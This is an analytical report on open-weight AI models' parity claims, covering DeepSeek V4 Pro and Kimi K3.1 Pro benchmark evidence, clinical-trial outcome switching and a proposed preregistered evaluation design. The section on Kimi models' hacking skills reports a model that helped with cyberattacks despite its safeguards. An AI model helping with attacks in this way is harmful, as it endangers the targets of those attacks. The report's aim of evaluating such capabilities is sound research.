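V4 Pro's hacking score in the table is partly a prediction. CAISI ran the model on only some of the 285 challenges, without saying how many, and used its statistical model to estimate the rest. This is the only cyber test, so it determines a fifth of the weighted result. Even if V4 Pro had equaled Opus 4.6 on hacking, its deficit with the domains weighted equally would still be 4.9 points.

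The cost comparison depended most on the choice of rival. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. AISI compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 and calculated that V4 Pro was about 45 times cheaper. Each comparison uses only tasks that both of its models solved. CAISI's comparison is useful to a buyer who is already looking for a cheap model, but it can't show how much a buyer would save by switching from an expensive one. CAISI's exclusions did not affect the eight-month estimate.

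### How well the eight-month estimate holds up

CAISI can be criticized for getting its answer from three tests, building two of them, keeping one of those two private and publishing no plan. It is also a US government agency that was judging a Chinese company. However, V4 Pro still trails Opus 4.6 when both of CAISI's own tests are removed, by 4.7 points if domains are weighted equally and by 1.9 points if tests are. The 1.9-point gap is due entirely to ARC-AGI-2.

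Dropping all three disputed tests would leave six that barely separate strong models, so near-ties on those six are weak evidence that two models are equally capable. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro on CAISI's scale and leads it by more than 30 points on each of the disputed three, but its average lead on the other six is only 4 points. Three of the six are mathematics contests on which every model scored at least 90%. CAISI therefore had good reason to add harder tests.

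Keeping test questions private has a similar justification. DeepSeek couldn't have trained on PortBench because its questions are private, although this also means nobody outside CAISI can check it. The ARC-AGI-2 questions are only semi-private, since some outside companies may have seen them.

Poor hosting probably doesn't explain V4 Pro's low scores. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings, including maximum reasoning. To check for faults, it repeated GPQA Diamond and got 90%, compared with DeepSeek's 90.1%. This makes a serious fault in answering short questions very unlikely. It is weaker evidence against faults in agent tasks, which last much longer and depend on the scaffold, and two of the three decisive tests are agent tasks.

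DeepSeek's own report also describes V4 Pro as behind the frontier in both reasoning and agent work. AISI estimates a lag of five months on short hacking tasks, which is within DeepSeek's range of three to six months and shorter than CAISI's figure.

At most, this evidence shows that V4 Pro was about level with two-month-old closed models on science questions and contest mathematics, slightly behind them on software repair, and far behind on abstract puzzles, hacking challenges and rewriting whole programs. An overall lag of three to eight months is defensible, depending on how much weight each skill gets. The evidence doesn't support calling V4 Pro equal to the frontier in April 2026, because GPT-5.5 tied or beat it on all nine of CAISI's tests.

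### Kimi K3.1 Pro's results table

Moonshot AI made a broader claim for K3.1 Pro in October, that it matched or approached the strongest closed models in coding, agent work and knowledge. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release of the weights, reprints much of the company's table. On 24 of its tests, K3.1 Pro compares with three closed rivals as follows:

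| Closed rival | Tests with both scores | K3.1 Pro leads | Ties | K3.1 Pro trails | Median difference | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 | +0.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22 | 14 | 1 | 7 | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 | +1.9 | +1.8 |

The last two columns are in points and again leave out tests that use ratings. Against Opus 5.5 and Astra, the median and the average have opposite signs because K3.1 Pro wins narrowly on many tests and loses heavily on two. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a scientific computing test, it scored 38.1%, compared with 63.3% for Opus and 68.1% for Astra. On ProgramBench, a coding test, it scored 31.5%, compared with 65.0% for Opus and 50.0% for Astra. Moonshot AI published both results, although leaving them out would have put K3.1 Pro half a point ahead of Opus on average.

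The evidence is narrower than the number of wins suggests. The 24 rows include two versions each of a 3D-modeling test, a test of professional tasks and an internal coding test. On one of the internal tests, no closed model has a score. Four more rows are visual tests on which K3.1 Pro and all three closed rivals score between 87% and 98%, which leaves little room for a difference.

The table compares K3.1 Pro with the right rivals, since Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index at the time. Its main weakness is that the rivals' scores come from a mix of public leaderboards, other companies' announcements and Moonshot AI's own runs. Maier's newsletter on Moonshot AI reports that, according to the footnotes, K3.1 Pro ran at maximum effort, mostly in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Using a competitor's scaffold is unlikely to have favored K3.1 Pro, but the table isn't a controlled comparison,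 and leads of one or two points in it mean little.

A scoring rule could have decided one of K3.1 Pro's wins. On OfficeQA Pro v2, a test of financial analysis, Moonshot AI reports 64.4% for K3.1 Pro and 62.2% for Opus 5.5. It scored rivals' runs as zero if they had looked up reference answers online. The rule is sensible, but if it lost Opus credit on 2.2% of the questions, it accounts for the entire gap. According to the footnotes, Moonshot AI also chose the threshold that tasks had to reach to count towards the ProgramBench score. K3.1 Pro lost badly on that test, so the choice can't have helped it much.

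### What independent testers found

Artificial Analysis must have used Moonshot AI's own service for the first scores it published in October, because nobody outside the company had the weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November, and EconoTimes dates it to 4 November. Few people can rerun the tests even now, because the files are far too large for an ordinary computer. 问舟 puts them at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed.

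The early results were good for Moonshot AI. Willison reported Intelligence Index scores of 55 for K3.1 Pro and 53 for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis measured 67.2%, slightly more than the 65.7% in the company's table. This is a real check because the two ran the test separately. The table's scores on GDPval-AA and AutomationBench-AA also match Artificial Analysis' figures, but they don't provide the same check, because those are Artificial Analysis' own versions of the tests and Moonshot AI may have copied the numbers.

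Franzen compares Artificial Analysis' scores for K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 test by test:

| Test | K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 73% | 70% |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 31% | 26% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 52% | 61% |
| CritPt (physics) | 25% | 32% |
| GDPval-AA (office work, rating) | 1,846 | 1,866 |

K3.1 Pro does better on two kinds of practical work and worse on difficult academic questions. Moonshot AI's table shows K3.1 Pro ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, 70.0% to 67.7%, but in a version that lets models use tools. Buyers who need a model to search for answers could therefore reach a different conclusion from the same questions than buyers who need it to reason without tools.

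K3.1 Pro's two-point lead over Astra on the index depends on which tests are included. Artificial Analysis built that version of the index from ten tests, which did not include Terminal-Bench-Science. If it had been an eleventh test with a weight of one eleventh, K3.1 Pro would have trailed Astra by about one point and Opus 5.5 by five points instead of three, based on Moonshot AI's own scores.

"Three points behind the leader" was accurate at the launch on 23 October, but four days later version 5 of the index widened the gap to Opus 5.5 from three points to 12.

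K3.1 Pro had a less flattering result on Agent Arena, which is run by the same company as the Arena voting site. Agent Arena uses signals from real working sessions instead of votes between two answers. These signals include whether users confirm that a task is done, praise or complain, or have to correct the model, and whether the model's commands fail. It then uses a statistical method with random assignment to estimate how much better or worse than average each model makes the outcome. 问舟 reports that after more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro was 5.1% better than average, up from 0.9% for Kimi K3. It ranked first among open models but only 13th overall. Fewer than 12 companies may have been ahead, since one company can have several models or settings on the list, but 13th is still well below K3.1 Pro's fourth place on the Intelligence Index.

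### A deliberately weaker skill

Kimi models have trailed most clearly in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Kimi K3's launch and four days before its weights were due. It included ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write a working attack for a given software vulnerability. K3 scored 32.2%, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The American models gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 never did. With no successes in 41 tasks, K3's true success rate could still be as high as 7%, but that is far below the American models' 49%.

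The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps. TechInformed reports that K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, after the testers had given it initial access. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network was also easier to attack than a real one because, as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes, such simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. UK AISI and CAISI judged K3 to be significantly below the latest models with strong hacking skills. K3 was close to the best closed models on many coding tests at the time, which shows that a good coding score is weak evidence of hacking skill.

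K3 could still do harm despite the gap in ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

Moonshot AI then deliberately limited the same skill in K3.1 Pro, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) linked the decision to growing fears of AI-driven hacking. The company had found that the model got better at attacks as its training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. It removed security-related data from two stages of training and measured the effect on an internal test, which gives the model three attempts to take control of recently patched software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained on all the data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks. The released version failed twice as often but still succeeded on 81.0%.

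K3.1 Pro also seems to have remained strong at hacking. In Artificial Analysis' results, it scored 95% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, up from K3's 58%, and 64% on a combined cyber index, up from 41%. Moonshot AI says the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. As Maier points out, outsiders can't check this comparison because it is based on an internal test. If the statement is right, K3.1 Pro lags by three months or more in hacking, although the company claims near-parity elsewhere. July's finding about K3 can't settle the matter, because K3.1 Pro had much more training and the tests are different.

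### How long the claim stayed true

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 13 days after K3.1 Pro's weights became public. By then, Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2. By early December, K3.1 Pro was 18 or 19 points behind Fable 5.2 on the Intelligence Index.

Open models also trailed a closed model that had been on sale before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. On the harder tasks in GDPx, a test that Kan and colleagues launched on 1 November, Opus 5.5 led with 12%, and the leaderboard of late November still had no open model above 10.1%. Kan and colleagues also describe Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test that Moonshot AI put first in its announcement, as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

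The evidence supports a stronger claim for K3.1 Pro than for V4 Pro. In late October 2026, K3.1 Pro performed within a few points of the best public closed models on most tests of coding, office work and image understanding, and an independent index placed it above GPT-6 Astra and below Claude Opus 5.5. K3.1 Pro was far behind both models on scientific computing and on ProgramBench, and behind Opus 5.5 on difficult academic questions. The claim should include its date, because the model could not be downloaded until 4 November and closed developers had moved well ahead by mid-November.

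## What outcome switching in clinical trials shows

Medical researchers have studied selective reporting for much longer than AI researchers have, and with better evidence. A clinical trial normally has a written plan, so outsiders can compare what the researchers intended to measure with what they published. These comparisons show how often researchers change their measures without saying so, and how much making the plans public has helped.

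### How a failed trial becomes a success

A trial's primary outcome is the measure used to judge whether the treatment worked, such as the share of patients who die within a year. Researchers choose it in advance and usually use it to calculate how many patients they need. Secondary outcomes are the other effects they plan to measure, such as pain or days in hospital. The protocol is the full plan for the trial, and a registry is a public database, such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers post a dated summary of it.

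Researchers can switch outcomes by leaving out the planned primary outcome, demoting it to a secondary one, promoting a secondary outcome in its place or introducing a new one. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a 2026 literature review, also counts a change in when the outcome is measured, because a benefit at six weeks may have disappeared by six months.

Suppose a useless drug goes through a trial with one primary and 12 secondary outcomes. At the usual 5% level, the drug has a 2.5% chance of a significant benefit on the primary outcome, since half of the false results favor the drug and half count against it. If the researchers can call any of the 13 outcomes primary after seeing the data, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of an apparent success is

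1 − 0.975<sup>13</sup> ≈ 28%.

The chance is lower if the outcomes are related, as two measures of pain would be. Every number in the resulting paper could be correct, and a reader without the plan could not notice the switch.

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome, such as new evidence that a measure is unreliable. CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that hundreds of medical journals endorse, allows such changes as long as the paper declares and explains them.

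### Comparing plans with publications

*Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared the protocols of 102 trials, approved by two Danish ethics committees in 1994 and 1995, with the published results. In 82 trials, the protocol or the publication defined a primary outcome, and in 51 of these (62%) the two differed in a major way. Researchers had demoted a planned primary outcome in 26 trials and omitted one in 20. None of the publications mentioned a change of plan. When asked whether they had left out any outcomes, 42 of the 49 researchers who replied said no, although the documents showed that all 42 had.

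The changes did not consistently favor positive findings. They favored statistically significant results in 16 trials and non-significant ones in 14, and were mixed or unclear in the other 21. Chan and colleagues suggest several reasons why researchers might favor a non-significant result. For example, a significant result may have shown that the new treatment was worse, or the researchers may have wanted to find no difference, as in a study of side effects.

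Their analysis of all outcomes gives clearer evidence of bias. The odds that a publication fully reported a measure of benefit were 2.4 times as high if the result was significant. The odds would differ by that much if, for example, publications fully reported 71% of significant results and 50% of the others.

Registries later let researchers make such comparisons without access to private files. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) examined 323 cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology trials from leading journals. Only 147 had a clear primary outcome registered before the trial ended. In 46 of these (31%), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. Mathieu and colleagues could assess the effect of the change in 23 of the 46, and in 19 of those it favored statistically significant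 results.

The drop from 62% in the Danish files to 31% isn't evidence of improvement. Protocols contain more detail than registry entries, so they give more opportunities to find a discrepancy, and the 31% covers only properly registered trials.

The 83% share of changes that favored significance is also unusually high. *Estimating the Prevalence of Discrepancies Between Study Registrations and Publications* (2023), a review of 89 articles, combined 24 surveys and estimated that 49% to 66% of outcome changes favored significant results. Switching is common, but many switches don't make the treatment look better.

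It is harder to measure how much switching exaggerates treatment benefits. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, found a changed primary outcome in 130 of 389 trials. Reported effects, measured as odds ratios, were on average 16% larger in trials with a change than in trials without one. But when they excluded trials that compared more than two groups, the difference shrank to 4%, which could easily be chance.

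### The same trials in two sets of records

A company seeking US approval for a drug must register its supporting trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must later submit the raw data and the results for the outcomes it planned, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses. The FDA's files therefore contain results that may never appear in a journal.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used these files to check the published record on 12 antidepressants. They found 74 trials with 12,564 patients:

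| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Journals published 51 of the trials and presented 94% of those as positive, but the FDA had judged only 51% of the full set, including unpublished trials, to be positive. Unpublished trials account for about half of that difference. If the journals had reported the same 51 trials accurately, 37 (73%) would have been positive. The other 11 trials presented as positive had failed on their planned primary outcome. The papers left that outcome out for nine of these trials, and for the other two they gave more prominence to a positive result on another measure.

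Selective publication and selective reporting also exaggerated the drugs' average benefit. Turner and colleagues measured this benefit as the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation. The FDA's data gave 0.31 for all the trials and 0.37 for the published ones, while the journal articles gave 0.41. The drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's data, but the two practices together made the benefit look about a third larger.

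Few of the articles named a primary outcome, so the researchers used whichever comparison came first in the results section. They also could not tell whether the companies had withheld negative results or the journals had rejected them.

A paper with an accurate results section can also have a misleading abstract. *The Cumulative Effect of Reporting and Citation Biases on the Apparent Efficacy of Treatments* examined 105 trials of antidepressants, including the same 74. Of the 15 negative trials that journals had published as negative, five had an abstract that concluded the treatment was effective.

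### How journals responded to corrections

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether journals would correct switched outcomes after being told about them. The researchers checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the protocol or, if no protocol from before the trial was available, with the registry entry. If a paper declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported. They sent the journal a letter about each trial with undeclared discrepancies.

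Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter. Most of the discrepancies involved secondary outcomes. The trials had planned an average of 12 secondary outcomes each and reported 55% of them. The papers also included an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without identifying them as new. The most serious fault, leaving out a planned primary outcome altogether, occurred in 13 trials (19%).

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
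|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |

The two journals that rejected every letter had the best records on primary outcomes, so a journal's willingness to print criticism is a poor guide to the quality of its trial reports. *The Lancet* published most of its letters, but after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* accepted its letters only as online comments, though it also formally corrected one trial.

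Some editors tried to shift responsibility. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that interested readers could compare the documents, a task that took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* said that errors in a registry were mainly the responsibility of the people who ran it. Both journals also said that they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although their papers included several unplanned ones.

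More seriously, the editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that planning in advance was important but "not an altar at which to worship", and said they had reviewed the trials and found nothing that would change the conclusions. They may have been right about those trials, since Goldacre and colleagues recorded whether outcomes had changed, but not whether the changes made the treatments look better. However, CONSORT already allows justified changes and asks only that authors declare them. The COMPare team did this in its own paper, identifying two outcomes the team had added at the end of the study.

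The team published all its data, and readers found two errors among 756 recorded discrepancies. There may be others that nobody has reported.

### What registration changed

From 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients if they wanted to publish it in a member journal. Thousands of other journals now say they follow the same rule, but enforcement has been weak. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* found 181 trials subject to such a rule in five psychiatry journals. Of these, 21 were not registered and 61 were registered late.

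Evidence that registration matters comes from trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. All the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

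Twelve of the later trials reported a significant benefit on another measure related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the primary outcome, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%), about the same share as before 2000.

Still, this comparison can't prove that registration caused the change. All of the later trials were registered before publication and none of the earlier ones were, so the effect of registration can't be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge this and consider several other explanations. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. They found no sign that later trials compared new treatments with stronger alternatives, since about 60% of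 trials in both periods used a placebo.

Their list of trials allows a check of one more explanation. Many of the earlier trials measured something that is relatively easy to change, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, while most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and other events. Sorting the trials takes some judgment, but one reasonable division gives these results:

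| Primary outcome | Benefit, before 2000 | Benefit, 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, heart attacks and other events | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Blood pressure, artery width and other measurements | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |

If each kind of trial had kept its earlier success rate, the new mix of trials would have lowered the overall rate only from 57% to 52%. The shift to harder outcomes therefore explains little of the fall to 8%.

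Of the 25 later trials, 18 received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Many of the researchers must therefore have registered their outcomes years after they began, and perhaps after some had seen data. Registration could still have made it harder to switch outcomes at publication, but these trials are a poor test of registration before a trial starts.

A better comparison would use registered and unregistered trials from the same years, although researchers who register on time may also be more careful in other ways. The 2023 review found only four articles that compared trials registered in advance with trials registered late. Their combined result is too imprecise to use, since trials registered in advance could be anywhere from about half to more than twice as likely as those registered late to have a changed primary outcome.

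### How often outcomes still change

Registration has not ended outcome switching. Across 70 surveys covering 6,314 studies, *Estimating the Prevalence of Discrepancies Between Study Registrations and Publications* estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. The figure was no lower in more recent surveys. Authors disclosed the discrepancy in an estimated 4% to 19% of the studies that had one.

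The rate of outcome switching varies widely between fields. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* found changed primary outcomes in 8 of 45 trials (18%). *Discrepancies Between Pre-Specified and Reported Primary Outcomes* found them in 76 of 285 trials of treatments for digestive and liver diseases (27%), most often because the time of measurement had changed. For COVID-19 treatments, *Transparency and Reporting Characteristics of COVID-19 Randomized Controlled Trials* found changes in 104 of 212 trials (49%), and only 16 of the reports gave a reason. Researchers planned many of these trials quickly, while knowledge of the disease was changing, so some of the changes were probably sensible.

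Surveys that look only at the latest registry entry miss some of the changes, because researchers can edit their entries. *Frequency of Multiple Changes to Prespecified Primary Outcomes of Clinical Trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined every version of the entries for 292 trials at German university hospitals. In 161 trials (55%), the primary outcome had changed, though many of the changes were minor, such as added detail about how to measure it. In 67 trials (23%), researchers had added, dropped, promoted or demoted a primary outcome. Of the 161 trials with any change, only two mentioned one in the publication. In 41 trials, the publication matched the latest entry, and only the registry's history showed that the plan had changed.

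Reporting of antidepressant trials has improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier study with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. The published effect size was 0.29 and the FDA's was 0.24, so publication inflated the benefit by about a fifth, compared with a third for the older drugs. Registration may have contributed, but a 2007 US law had also made companies report their results, and the newer trials were about three times as large. This before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as the one for heart trials.

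### Non-inferiority trials

Most trials test whether a new treatment is better than a placebo or an older treatment. A non-inferiority trial tests whether it is at most slightly worse than the standard treatment, which makes it the closest medical counterpart of a parity claim. Doctors might accept a slightly less effective drug if it is cheaper, safer or easier to take, just as a buyer might accept a slightly weaker open model because it costs less. The researchers set a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept, and the new treatment passes if the confidence interval for the difference rules out a larger loss.

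Suppose the standard treatment cures 80% of 1,000 patients and the new one cures 76% of another 1,000. The new treatment is 4 points worse, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 7.6 points worse to 0.4 points worse. The new treatment fails with a margin of 5 points and passes with a margin of 8. The whole interval is below zero, so the new treatment is significantly worse than the standard one even when it passes.

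Researchers who set the margin after seeing this interval can guarantee success by choosing any number above 7.6. They might be able to defend that number, because sensible doctors disagree about how much effectiveness is worth giving up for convenience. When they chose the margin therefore matters as much as their argument for it.

A margin set in advance can still be too wide. Suppose 70% of patients recover with a placebo and 80% with the standard treatment. With a margin of 15 points and 1,000 patients in each group, a new drug that does nothing would pass about 74% of the time. So the margin has to be smaller than the standard treatment's benefit, preferably much smaller. A 10-point margin would be too wide for the same reason on a benchmark where a weak model scores 85% and the best one 95%.

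Even reasonable margins can add up. If a drug that is 4 points worse than the standard treatment passes and becomes the new standard, the next drug can pass while being another 4 points worse. Gaps add up in the same way when an open model comes within a few points of a closed model that has fallen behind the leader.

The choice of outcome can also make a non-inferiority trial too easy to pass. Two painkillers will look equally good in patients who have little pain, just as two models will on a test where both score near the maximum.

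*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 15 of 17 very large non-inferiority trials reached non-inferiority, while only 33 of all 120 very large trials in its sample showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Generous non-inferiority margins could explain part of the difference. But researchers also tend to run non-inferiority trials on treatments they already expect to be about as good as the standard one, and showing that a treatment is not much worse is a lower bar than showing that it is better.

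Direct evidence on changed margins is scarce. The 2023 review includes a 2015 study by Dekkers and colleagues, which compared the margins in protocols and publications and found that they were reported incompletely and inconsistently. Primary outcomes don't seem to change more often in non-inferiority trials than in others. Among the trials for which Chen and colleagues could calculate an effect, the primary outcome had changed in 5 of 31 non-inferiority trials (16%) and 95 of 307 others (31%), a difference that could be due to chance.

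### How far the comparison with AI goes

Rates of outcome switching in medical trials can't be applied to AI developers. Researchers switch an outcome when they name one measure in advance and report another, but a developer that releases a model has usually not promised to report any particular test. A release is closer to a product announcement than to a trial report, and it may list dozens of tests without saying which one matters most. Readers might expect to see the tests that the developer reported for its previous model, but reporting them once doesn't commit the developer to reporting them again.

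Repeating a test on an AI model is also much easier than repeating a trial. The heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin studied each cost more than $500,000 a year and often lasted several years. An outsider can run an open model on a public benchmark within days, for far less money. Downloaded weights also stay the same even if the developer later changes or withdraws its service. Outsiders are therefore likely to discover a false score on a well-known test.

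Cheap testing helps developers select results too, since a research team normally gets only one set of patients and one set of results.

Switching benchmarks is weaker evidence of selective reporting than switching outcomes in a clinical trial. A benchmark can become too easy within months, so developers may have a good reason to replace it, whereas survival after a heart attack means the same thing in every trial.

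A model trained on a benchmark's questions is only partly like a drug that improves a laboratory measurement without helping patients live longer. A drug cannot memorize the answers to a trial, so medicine's rules for reporting outcomes do nothing to prevent training on benchmark questions.

The largest difference from clinical trials is that no regulator holds a complete set of AI developers' results. Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials because companies had to give the FDA results they didn't want to publish. Bodies such as CAISI and AISI run their own tests, which can contradict a developer's claims but can't show how many other tests or versions the developer tried.

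The antidepressant trials also show why a plan isn't enough. FDA statisticians, whose job was to check results against the plans, did not count the 11 failed trials as successes, but journals published the same 11 as positive. Registries later gave editors and reviewers a way to check, but many didn't use it. Reminding them may not be enough. The 2023 review describes an experiment in which sending peer reviewers a study's registered details did not reduce discrepancies. A second project assigned one reviewer to look for discrepancies, but it tested only whether this was practical.

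A published plan for testing an AI model would similarly help only if someone had the time and the duty to compare the release with the plan and any earlier versions of it. They would also have to work faster than medical journals do. The results table for Kimi K3.1 Pro was published in October 2026. With *The Lancet*'s average delay of 150 days, a correction would appear in March 2027, but the model had already fallen well behind the leader by early December.

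## Writing a preregistered evaluation suite

Researchers preregister a study by publishing a dated plan of their tests and analysis before any results exist. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes the usual routine, in which researchers then follow the plan as closely as they can and report every departure from it. In some versions, reviewers also judge the plan before the work begins.

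A plan for testing a parity claim takes eight steps:

1. State the claim and the results that would refute it.
2. Define the pool of eligible benchmarks.
3. Fix the suite, or fix the method for drawing it from the pool.
4. Write a rule that picks the rival models.
5. Fix the scaffolds, token budgets, effort settings and number of attempts.
6. Choose one primary measure and an equivalence margin.
7. Fix the analysis, including the treatment of failed runs.
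8. Publish the dated plan, and later every result and every deviation.

### The claim and the pool

The claim that an open model "has caught up" is too vague to test. A tester could instead claim that the model is at most a few points behind the best public closed model, on average, across a defined range of work. A claim about a single skill is easier to test and suits a buyer who needs that skill, although other people may generalize from it to other skills. Policymakers usually want to know the lag in months, but measuring it also requires scores for a series of older closed models under the same conditions.

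*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, asks evaluators to name the results that could have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, made specific commitments about its abstract that depended on what it would find. Someone testing a parity claim could likewise write a headline for each possible result in advance.

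The pool of tests can be a list of named tests or a rule for admitting them. A list is easy to check, but a tester who knows the models' strengths can slant it. A rule such as "every test with at least 200 tasks on which no public model scores above 90%" is harder to slant and also removes tests that have become too easy, though a minimum size excludes some valuable agent tests. The tester should apply the rule before the open model has any scores. Tests that share questions should count once. Lin and Lin grouped such benchmarks into families for their analysis, and a plan could admit one test from each family.

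### A fixed suite or a random draw

With a fixed suite, testers set up each test once and can compare successive models directly. But it goes stale, and developers can train toward it. An expiry date helps with staleness. If testers run the old and new suites on the same models at each changeover, readers can see how much of any change in the gap between open and closed models comes from the tests.

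A suite is harder to train toward if the tester draws it after the model's release. The tester publishes a numbered list of the pool and a short program that turns a random number into a selection. The number comes from a source nobody involved controls, such as the first draw of a named public lottery after the release. Anyone can then rerun the program to check the selection. The plan should allow only one draw, because a tester who could draw again might stop at a favorable selection.

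Suppose a developer can train specially for 15 tests and gain 6 points on each. If those 15 tests are the suite, the model's average rises by 6 points. If the suite is instead 15 tests drawn at random from a pool of 45 that includes them, the developer will have prepared for about five, and the average rises by about 2 points. Random selection doesn't help if the developer has trained on the whole pool, so the pool also needs private tests or new questions.

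There is little evidence on how well random drawing works for AI benchmarks. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) proposed a similar approach for medical AI: changing the official test data regularly or continually releasing new data. It called ordinary preregistration impractical because researchers develop models by exploring. That is a good objection to preregistering how a model will be built, but evaluators can still preregister a test of a finished model.

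### Rivals and running conditions

The plan should include a rule for choosing the closed model to compare against, because a better one may appear between registration and testing. One unambiguous rule is to use the public closed model with the highest score on a named index at noon the day before the open weights come out. If the claim is about one skill, the index should measure that skill. A tester could also run the top three closed models and use whichever scores highest on the suite, but taking the best of three scores would give the closed side an advantage from luck.

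Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recommends recording the exact model version, full prompts, token limits, number of retries and rules for excluding answers. For an open model, the record should also identify the exact weights file and any compression. Vaccaro also asks researchers to disclose pilot runs, since someone who tried fifteen prompts may have kept the one that gave the expected result.

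For a claim about capability, the primary comparison should use the same scaffold for both models, and a second comparison can use the best scaffold for each. Token budgets may differ between tests but not between models. CAISI, for example, allowed one million weighted tokens on two agent tests and half a million on another. Testers can set such limits by trying older models first and checking that the limit cuts few runs short.

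Testers can't fix some conditions before a new open model is released, such as its host and the settings its developer recommends. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) offers a two-stage form that can address this. In the first stage, researchers define the problem and the measure of success before training a model. In the second, they register the model's details and any changes to the first stage before testing it. A benchmark tester could register the claim, pool, margin and rules before the release, then add the host and settings after the release but before any scored run.

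If another AI model grades the answers, the plan also has to specify the grader and its instructions. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) used two AI graders and called in a human when they disagreed on more than 25% of a round. Graders that were reliable on one set of problems were not always reliable on another, so testers need to check the grader on each test.

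### The measure, the margin and failed runs

Preregistering a single primary measure prevents anyone from choosing among several results afterward. The average difference in points is easy to understand. The number of tests won is even simpler, but it counts a narrow loss the same as a heavy one. A statistical ability scale accounts better for differences in test difficulty, but few readers can check it.

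When Lin and Lin gave less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions, their rankings predicted unseen results about as well as rankings that weighted all benchmarks equally. A tester can therefore use simple weights in the main analysis and report results with other weights alongside it.

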